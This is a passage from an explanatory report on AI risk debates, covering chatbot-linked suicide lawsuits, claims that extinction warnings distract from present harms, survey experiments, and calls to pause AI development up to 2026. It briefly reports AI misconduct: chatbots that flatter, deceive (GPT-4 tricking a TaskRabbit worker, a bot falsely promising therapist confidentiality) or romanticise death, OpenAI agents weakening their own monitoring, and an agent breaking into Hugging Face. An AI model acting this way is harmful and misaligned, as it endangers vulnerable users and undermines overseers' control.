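Aaronson's count of zero deaths soon became disputable. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to his romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled several lawsuits early in 2026 over self-harm and suicide among teenagers, and filed for bankruptcy in October.

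Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.AI's data. They said the company held intimate conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that testers from two consumer groups had talked to a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised to keep everything they shared private. A buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), and the company says the platform will keep operating under its new owner.

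In November 2025, lawyers for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, filed seven more suits against OpenAI, alleging that it had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that the model was manipulative and too eager to please. The Japanese incident log 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう summarises the suits, citing the Associated Press. By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiffs include a father who says that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with his 15-year-old son. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter liability that applies to products.

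In a case that does not involve suicide, a Seattle family alleges that ChatGPT gave their daughter fatal advice about seizure medication (WPXI, *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death*, 2026).

These are allegations, and a settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death. The number of suits is also a poor measure of the total effect. The World Health Organization's figures imply that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users resemble everyone else, about 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered that number by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 1,000 deaths a year, and we can't determine from 33 lawsuits which is closer to the truth.

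Aaronson's standard for harm, 0.001% of that caused by road accidents, is easier to apply. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so the threshold is about 12 deaths a year. If a dozen claims a year like those in San Francisco are true, ChatGPT has reached the point where he thought fear might reasonably begin to outweigh curiosity.

### Benefits and faults found through use

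Researchers have measured some of the benefits more carefully. The economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own lines of work and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they report that the group with ChatGPT took 40% less time and graders rated its work 18% higher. The tasks were short, so the effect on a whole job may be smaller. Still, saving hundreds of millions of people a modest amount of time is a large benefit, and there is no obvious way to weigh it against a child's death.

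Use has also revealed faults that developers had missed. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that misuse often took "different forms than we feared most". But the company learned this from GPT-3, which it had opened to developers and researchers in June 2020, so much of this learning did not require a free public product. The restricted releases of 2026 support the same conclusion.

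Some faults probably appear only after a wide release, since few professional testers fall in love with a chatbot or confide in it every night for months. But release helps only to the extent that companies act on what they learn. In April 2025, OpenAI discovered that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. But the company had known since 2022 that training on people's ratings produces whatever people like to hear, and users' conversations with Sydney had shown in 2023 how intense such exchanges could become.

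The release did more to prepare public institutions. Within a year, the United States had an executive order on AI and Britain had set up an institute to test frontier models. The institute later tested the safeguards on Claude Fable. In its Preparedness Framework, a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, OpenAI (2023) also credited iterative deployment with improving its safety work. Governments might have acted without ChatGPT, but they had shown little urgency before it.

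### An illustration with invented numbers

If an early release brings dangerous systems closer, society has less time to prepare and must prepare faster to make up for it. Suppose dangerous systems are 120 months away without the release and 96 months away with it, and that society prepares at a steady rate in either case. The release leaves society better prepared when those systems arrive only if it raises that rate by more than 25%, since 120/96 is 1.25.

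Alexander noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which cut the time left from 20 years to eight. He thought they had overreacted. If the shift was justified and the release caused all of it, people would have had to prepare 2.5 times as fast to be equally ready.

Suppose a rival would have launched a similar chatbot six months later, with the same effects. In this example, a release speeds up progress by a quarter, since it fits 120 months of work into 96. After the six-month wait, the remaining 114 months of work would take 91.2 months (114/1.25), so dangerous systems would arrive after 97.2 months. OpenAI's decision would then have brought them forward by only 1.2 months.

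| Preparation rate after release | Effect of OpenAI's release if nobody else would have released | Effect if a rival would have released six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 14.4 units worse | 0.7 units worse |
| 1.25 | No difference | No difference |
| 1.5 | 24 units better | 1.2 units better |

If a rival would have launched anyway, the threshold stays at 1.25, but the possible gains and losses from OpenAI's release are 20 times smaller. OpenAI's defenders therefore can't use the rival to excuse the acceleration and still give the company full credit for alerting people, because the rival's launch would have alerted them too. This doesn't hold if the rival's launch would have taught people less. If society had prepared at a rate of 1.3 after the rival's launch and 1.5 after OpenAI's, OpenAI's release would have left society about 19 units better off.

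Nobody has measured the true rate, and it probably differs between kinds of preparation. Governments were doing so little about advanced AI in 2022 that their efforts have almost certainly grown by far more than a quarter. Researchers studying how to control AI systems have also had more money and better models to work with, but in October 2026 OpenAI still could not explain why its agents had weakened its monitoring.

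## Whether warnings of extinction distracted from present harms

Some critics of ChatGPT's release thought society was preparing for the wrong danger. They objected to where companies got their training data, how they treated the workers who cleaned up the models' output, and what happened when people believed that output. They thought talk of extinction drew attention away from these complaints, and many suspected this suited the companies.

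### The complaints

In late March 2023, days after an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) complained that the signatories were worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while companies were exploiting workers, taking other people's data, filling the world with synthetic media and gathering power into a few hands. The statement called for laws to make companies label machine-made media, disclose their training data and answer for what their products produced. It also called for the people most affected to have a say, such as workers who had developed post-traumatic stress while filtering chatbots' output. Margaret Mitchell, one of four people who wrote both the statement and the earlier "stochastic parrots" paper, called ignoring active harms "a privilege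 that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of an institute Gebru founded, gave a longer list of harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The list included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They accused employers of laying people off and hiring them back at lower pay to correct a machine's work. They also dismissed much corporate research as "junk science". OpenAI said that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but nobody outside the company could check this because OpenAI would not describe the data.

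That was a fair complaint at the time. But Bender and Hanna also denied that language models could reason at all, which is hard to maintain now that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This mistake doesn't undermine most of their list of harms, because harms such as wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition errors don't depend on whether language models can reason.

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor matched each fear in the open letter with a problem that people already had.

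| Fear in the letter | Problem they thought more pressing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will spread propaganda | People rely on false answers | The news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted by software |
| Machines will take all the jobs | Companies gain power over workers | People who filtered ChatGPT's text earned less than $2 an hour |
| Humanity will lose control | Attackers will hijack AI assistants | Users had already got confidential details out of almost every chatbot |

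Narayanan and Kapoor differed from Bender and Hanna about release. Bender and Hanna compared synthetic text to a pollutant that does more damage the longer the spill continues. Narayanan and Kapoor worried that alarm would lead companies to restrict access to their models, keeping outsiders from studying them. They also thought containment was hopeless, since a version of LLaMA already ran on a 2020 laptop. They favored regulating particular uses of AI through product safety and consumer protection law.

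### How a poor product can be dangerous

Aaronson had wondered how a glorified autocomplete could be too frightening to release, and Singh answered that people trust it more than they should. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise blamed automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. They mentioned a popular story about a dog that survived because ChatGPT gave its owner the right diagnosis. The public would hear less about people whom the chatbot misled about their own illnesses.

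A more accurate model can do more damage than a less accurate one if users trust it more and check it less. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers wrong, and its users know this and check nine answers in ten. Out of 1,000 answers, 30 will be both wrong and unchecked. If its successor gets only 5% wrong but users check just one answer in ten, 45 mistakes get through. If a third model gets 1% wrong and nobody checks anything, 10 get through. This kind of harm may therefore be worst when models are good but not yet excellent, although a single unchecked mistake can be more serious when people use the model for more important work.

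Some of the other complaints do not depend on how well AI works. An artist whose pictures a company took without paying has the same complaint whether or not the company's model draws well. The answer to Aaronson works less well for the claim that AI will shift power away from workers on a large scale. An employer might dismiss staff because a salesman exaggerated what the software could do, but would probably have to rehire some of them if the software was useless.

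### Whether extinction talk took attention away

In June 2023, the scientific journal *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial. In the part reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the editors argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also complained that executives and technologists dominated the conversation while other communities were left out. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes their request that governments invite researchers who study AI's harms, and people at particular risk from those harms, to consultations such as the Bletchley summit.

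Swoboda and colleagues examined each premise of the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In their reconstruction, extinction talk is said to have four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist. They found little support for any of these. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both that growth and the rise in extinction talk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Organisations working on AI ethics were still getting funding.

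One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that started this dispute. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because steady funding does not rule out distraction. If total funding for work on AI's dangers grew tenfold while ethics organisations received the same amount as before, their share would fall by 90%. They might have received much of the new money if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nobody knows whether they would have, and the critics would have to show this to prove their charge.

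Swoboda and colleagues concede that the two concerns sometimes compete. Someone worried about bias might pay to clean up training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. But other measures address both. Gebru and her co-authors wanted builders held accountable for their products because of present exploitation, and Weil wants stricter liability mainly because he fears catastrophe. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could help to prevent extinction threats. Another reply states the general point in its title, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

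### The survey experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. They assigned participants to four groups, three of which read five headlines with short introductions. One of these groups read about existential risks, one about present harms and one about AI's benefits, while the fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

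Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised afterwards that people might be confusing how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. So they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment, and about capability, likelihood and impact in the third.

The extinction headlines worked, in that they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms:

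| Rating of present harms | Change after extinction headlines |
|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 |
| Capability, third experiment (1 to 5) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood, second experiment (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact, second experiment (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction |
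| Impact, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.11, not significant |

The correction allows for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would appear to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The fall in perceived impact is the only result that favours the critics, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes had announced the study as being about "sci-fi doom", so she is unlikely to have been trying to help the people who warn of it.

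People in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That would be surprising if they were imagining the end of humanity. Campaigners have also struggled to get people to respond to the threat of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that extinction messages had not produced lasting mobilisation, whereas messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern.

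The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make ordinary readers indifferent to bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the people the critics had in mind, such as editors, foundations and legislators, who must choose which issues get limited space, money and time. The participants faced no such choice, and the extinction headlines they read did not displace stories about present harms such as wrongful arrests. They also answered immediately, after being asked directly about present harms, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do. Hoes was suitably modest when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present problems.

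### How much attention a remote danger deserves

Even if talk of extinction took attention from other subjects, this would be a mistake only if extinction deserved less attention than it got. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) accused *Nature* of forgetting a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about one in 100. As a very crude upper limit for AI, Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. With eight billion people at stake,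 even that risk would mean an expected loss of 800 lives.

A rule like this could forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a bad enough outcome. Price answers that people should rely on experts to decide which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Critics do not trust those probabilities. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complained that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air". Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument about speculation that passes for measurement in a 2024 essay listed on their site, AI as Normal Technology.

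Price points out that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to rely on either. But they had designed the seals and had results from two dozen flights, whereas nobody has test results from a superintelligence. His rule still shows that *Nature* had no good grounds for dismissing the danger altogether, since the editors would have needed to be almost certain that Russell and many other experts were wrong. It does not show how much money the danger deserves. It also supports taking a warning seriously more than it supports any particular remedy, because a remedy can do serious harm if the warning is false.

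### Whether the warnings served the companies

The journalist O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, wrote that apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting the future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and the use of AI in war, while executives get very rich. Bender called companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

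Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries normally play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. The comparison is imperfect because a warning about an AI model can also advertise its abilities, while a cancer warning doesn't make cigarettes more appealing. Narayanan and Kapoor called criticism that exaggerates a technology's power "criti-hype". But Bender's word "unsubstantiated" has become harder to defend because software maintainers have confirmed many of the flaws that Mythos found.

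The warnings may also bring companies convenient rules, but a company that tells officials its product is dangerous cannot be sure of a mild response. In 2023, executives made voluntary promises to Biden that Bender and Hanna considered toothless, and these probably placed little burden on the companies. But in June 2026, the US government's fear of Claude Fable led Anthropic to switch it off for everyone.

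The warnings have also won over people the companies would not have chosen to persuade. Bernie Sanders, an American senator who has spent his career attacking corporate power, took them up, and a guest on Bender's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 lamented that he had accepted them "hook, line, and sinker". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argued from the companies' own statements that their products should not exist, and objected to private companies having such power whether or not extinction was likely.

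Ball thinks that many of the people giving these warnings believe them. He cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who argues that the warnings may obscure real dangers whether or not anyone intends it. A company's financial interest is a reason to discount its testimony, but Hinton gave up a job at Google so he could speak freely.

### People and machines

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a statement on extinction from AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued in response the same day that the greatest risks in the history of technology had come from the people who controlled it. Gebru and her co-authors had likewise written that accountability belongs "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

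Ball applied this to the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and that many reporters said had "gone rogue". He cited Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In Ball's view, the operators could have switched the agent off at any time "had they been paying attention".

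He is right about who was responsible, which matters for lawsuits and regulation. His point is less reassuring about control, because OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agent had done it. A system may not stay safe for long if its safety depends on fallible people paying attention.

The general argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, runs as follows:

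1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, foolish or malicious.
2. Correcting those failings would therefore reduce the danger.
3. There are good reasons to correct them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the opening premise. Several research groups could each act sensibly and still publish results that are dangerous when combined. A defender of the premise could call combining them careless, but if every technological disaster counts as human failure, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The conclusion does not follow either, because people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which mistakes matter most, just as engineers study metal fatigue even though inspectors are supposed to notice cracks.

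### AI as normal technology

By 2026 the critics' views had diverged. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning about extinction. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon and said too little about current harms, but called his account of thinking inside the laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)". In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall mocked the habit of putting numbers on the risk of extinction, but warned left-leaning critics against dismissing the warnings by reflex.

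In October, Ball conceded less in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he argued that the industry had set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand. He thought the real counter-argument was about this framing, not the probabilities. His argument helps explain why interviewers ask Hinton so few hard questions, but it is not evidence about what a future system could do.

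Narayanan and Kapoor followed their criticism with a forecast, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as language models, from building useful products with it, such as a code editor with AI built in, and from the spread of those products. Individuals may try a product at once, but organisations take much longer to change how they work. A new model can therefore do very well on tests while most hospitals and courts work as they did before.

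In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, or making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. They see little hope of making models that nobody can misuse, and compare this to making computers that nobody can use for bad things. They do not oppose all regulation, and a review in the law journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

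The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replied in May 2026 that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, "myself included". That may explain why people read the essay, but it does not refute it. Events support a better objection, which is that slow adoption holds back hospitals much more than it does criminals, who do not need approval to try a new tool. Maintainers could not repair flaws as fast as Mythos found them, so in this case slow institutions made the danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster repairs are the kind of resilience they want.

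"AI as Normal Technology" presents gradual change as the median outcome and doesn't estimate how likely the extremes are. Someone could accept its forecast and still worry, as Price does, about the worst few per cent of cases. The paper's answer is that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, for example by concentrating control of the technology. Anyone who wants to stop AI development therefore has to consider the harm that stopping it would do if the warning is wrong.

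## The calls to pause or shut down AI

The first large campaign to stop AI development asked for a pause of only six months. It began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI introduced GPT-4. Staff at the institute, a non-profit with Tegmark as its president, wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others.

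### The pause letter

The letter had four main demands:

- Every laboratory should immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.
- The pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key companies. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.
- Meanwhile, laboratories and independent experts should agree on safety rules that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts should audit and oversee those rules.
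- Developers should also help governments to set up regulators, keep track of large stocks of computing power and make companies liable for harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) says that other AI research and the use of models already on the market could continue during the pause. The pause would therefore not have undone the release of ChatGPT.

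The signatories did not explain who would check that a laboratory had stopped training. The limit was also vague, because developers cannot be sure how powerful a model will be until they have trained it. The institute suggested measuring the total computation used to train a model instead. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so other companies would not have known exactly where the limit was.

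The best-known signatories included Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Marcus, Harris, Raskin and three DeepMind researchers also signed. The total is uncertain. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed more than 30,000 names on 31 March, but the institute's 5 May copy of the letter gives 27,565. The letter had leaked before its launch, and people had added false signatures.

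### Why people signed

In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) tried to find out what the signatories believed. They emailed 143 early signatories, including the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all those from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

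They signed anyway because they wanted somebody to take notice. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful. Others were addressing the public or politicians, including the roboticist Alan Winfield, who thought regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Many worried most about false information, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies.

The respondents also disagreed about what should happen next. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought even a 1% chance of human extinction was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

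Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted took part, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. The study can't establish what thousands of other signatories thought, but it shows that a signature was poor evidence that someone feared human extinction. It also weakens the complaint by Gebru and her co-authors that the signatories were ignoring present harms, since many participants had signed because of those harms.

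### Yudkowsky's shutdown

Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In his essay for *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He thought that making such a system safe could easily take 30 years and that people would get no second try. He therefore proposed much more drastic measures:

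- Governments would halt all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for themselves or their armies.
- They would shut down the large clusters of chips on which companies train the most powerful models, and track every such chip sold.
- They would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the limit as training methods became more efficient.
- They would enforce the ban even against countries that had not agreed to it, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

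The limit on computation would have to fall quickly as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, governments would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level after three years just to stop models from improving.

The last demand caused the most outrage. Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs, and some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional strikes, which the allies should carry out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. That clarification hardly makes the proposal less dangerous, because the target country might carry out its threat.

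His supporters answered that weapons treaties rest on a similar threat. A country that openly built biological weapons could expect diplomatic pressure, then sanctions and possibly an attack. If governments made the threat clear in advance, they might never have to carry it out. Such strikes also have precedents. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, and neither raid led to a full-scale war.

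But most arms treaties bind only the countries that sign them, as Yudkowsky conceded, and neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing a data centre in Russia or China would be much riskier.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely extinction would otherwise be. Suppose enforcement would halve the chance of extinction but add 10 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. For someone who thinks extinction is almost certain, enforcement would reduce the chance of extinction by about 50 points. Someone who puts that chance at 4% would expect a reduction of only two points, and should accept the trade only if extinction would be more than five times as bad as a nuclear war.

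### Enforcement and rivals

Even a voluntary pause requires companies to trust one another. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies lacked that trust.

Supporters of a pause reply that large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments could therefore track the chips and inspect the data centres. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could enforce any limit, but inspectors would need access to a company's records or software to tell whether a busy data centre was training a new model or answering users' questions.

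Another objection is that less careful rivals would use a pause to catch up. Andreessen argued in his June 2023 essay that the greatest risk was China achieving dominance in AI, and that the West should develop the technology as fast as it could. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

A lead over competitors could plausibly allow one short pause, but not a long one. A laboratory with a nine-month lead could stop for six months and still be ahead, but after a second such pause it would be three months behind. Yudkowsky's indefinite halt would therefore need China's agreement or submission. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some experts suggest a deal like those on nuclear arms, with limits and inspections on both sides. So far the two governments have only taken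 steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

### Whether researchers could use the time

Amodei made a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, when he was calling for a slowdown himself. He wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023, he argued, could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent later dangers was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two would now be very useful because current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

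He is probably right that time is worth more to safety researchers now, but he understates what they could have studied in 2023. The Future of Life Institute cited an example, published by OpenAI itself, in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Researchers could have kept studying GPT-4 during the pause. The signatories also wanted time to set up regulators and auditors, which does not require a more powerful model.

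Another worry is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump afterwards. If the computing power available to a laboratory grows fourfold every year, the laboratory could train with twice as much after a six-month pause as before it. After a three-year pause, it could train with 64 times as much and might skip several intermediate models that people could have learned from.

This objection is weak against a six-month pause but serious against a long pause that does not limit chip production. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, and governments could raise the limit in steps. Yudkowsky's plan largely avoids the problem because it also restricts chips.

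### The cost of delay

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain laboratory, called the six-month pause a terrible idea. He said people were already finding valuable uses for GPT-4 in education and health care, and a better model would help more. He and LeCun argued against the pause in an online discussion on 7 April 2023. LeCun accepted regulation of products but not of research, because he thought research would make the technology safer. The letter's proposal would have done almost the opposite, restricting the training of new models while leaving existing products on the market.

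Andreessen went further than either of them and called developing AI a moral obligation. Amodei takes the dangers much more seriously, but he has a personal reason to care about delay, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Delaying AI could lead to many deaths that it would otherwise have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a six-month delay would mean 3 million more deaths. That is about 0.04% of the eight billion people alive, so the pause would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. On the same assumptions, a 30-year halt would mean 180 million more deaths, and would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 2.25 points to save lives on average.

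Anyone who believes there is even a modest risk of extinction should therefore accept a short pause if it would help at all. LeCun would reply that a pause would not help, because research is how people make the technology safe. The calculation ignores future generations, and counting them would make extinction a much greater loss.

### After the letter

No laboratory paused in response. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", so the company may have complied for a while without changing its plans. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July.

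When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. Most of the people in Struckman and Kupiec's study had wanted that conversation more than the pause itself. One of them, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought companies had probably slowed down a little but said it was "impossible to know".

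### The Statement on Superintelligence

The next prominent demand concerned a more distant danger. On 22 October 2025, more than 800 people signed a Statement on Superintelligence, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right.

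A ban on superintelligence is easier to support than a ban on the next model because nobody would have to give up a product that already exists. It is harder to apply because laboratories would still have to decide which training run might produce superintelligence, and Yudkowsky had warned in 2023 that they could do so without noticing. The condition for lifting the ban is also unclear, and the ban might never be lifted if "broad consensus" means that both LeCun and Yudkowsky have to agree.

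### "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2026 people inside the AI labs began to ask for a way to slow down, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It also reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code.

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that the world would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan that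 many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Soares thought the signatories were still playing down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shared much of Soares's fear but thought a stronger letter would have attracted fewer important signatures.

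The mild wording also hid disagreements. Some signatories opposed any halt, while one OpenAI researcher thought an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. According to a rough count that Mowshowitz quoted, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Employees may have had many reasons for not signing, but the figures are too low to show that most wanted even the option of a slowdown.

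### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposed a more definite plan in September, after seeing how OpenAI's agents had behaved at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted each company to let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for its rivals.

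Altman and Musk quickly agreed with the Anthropic chief's call for an AI slowdown, but President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

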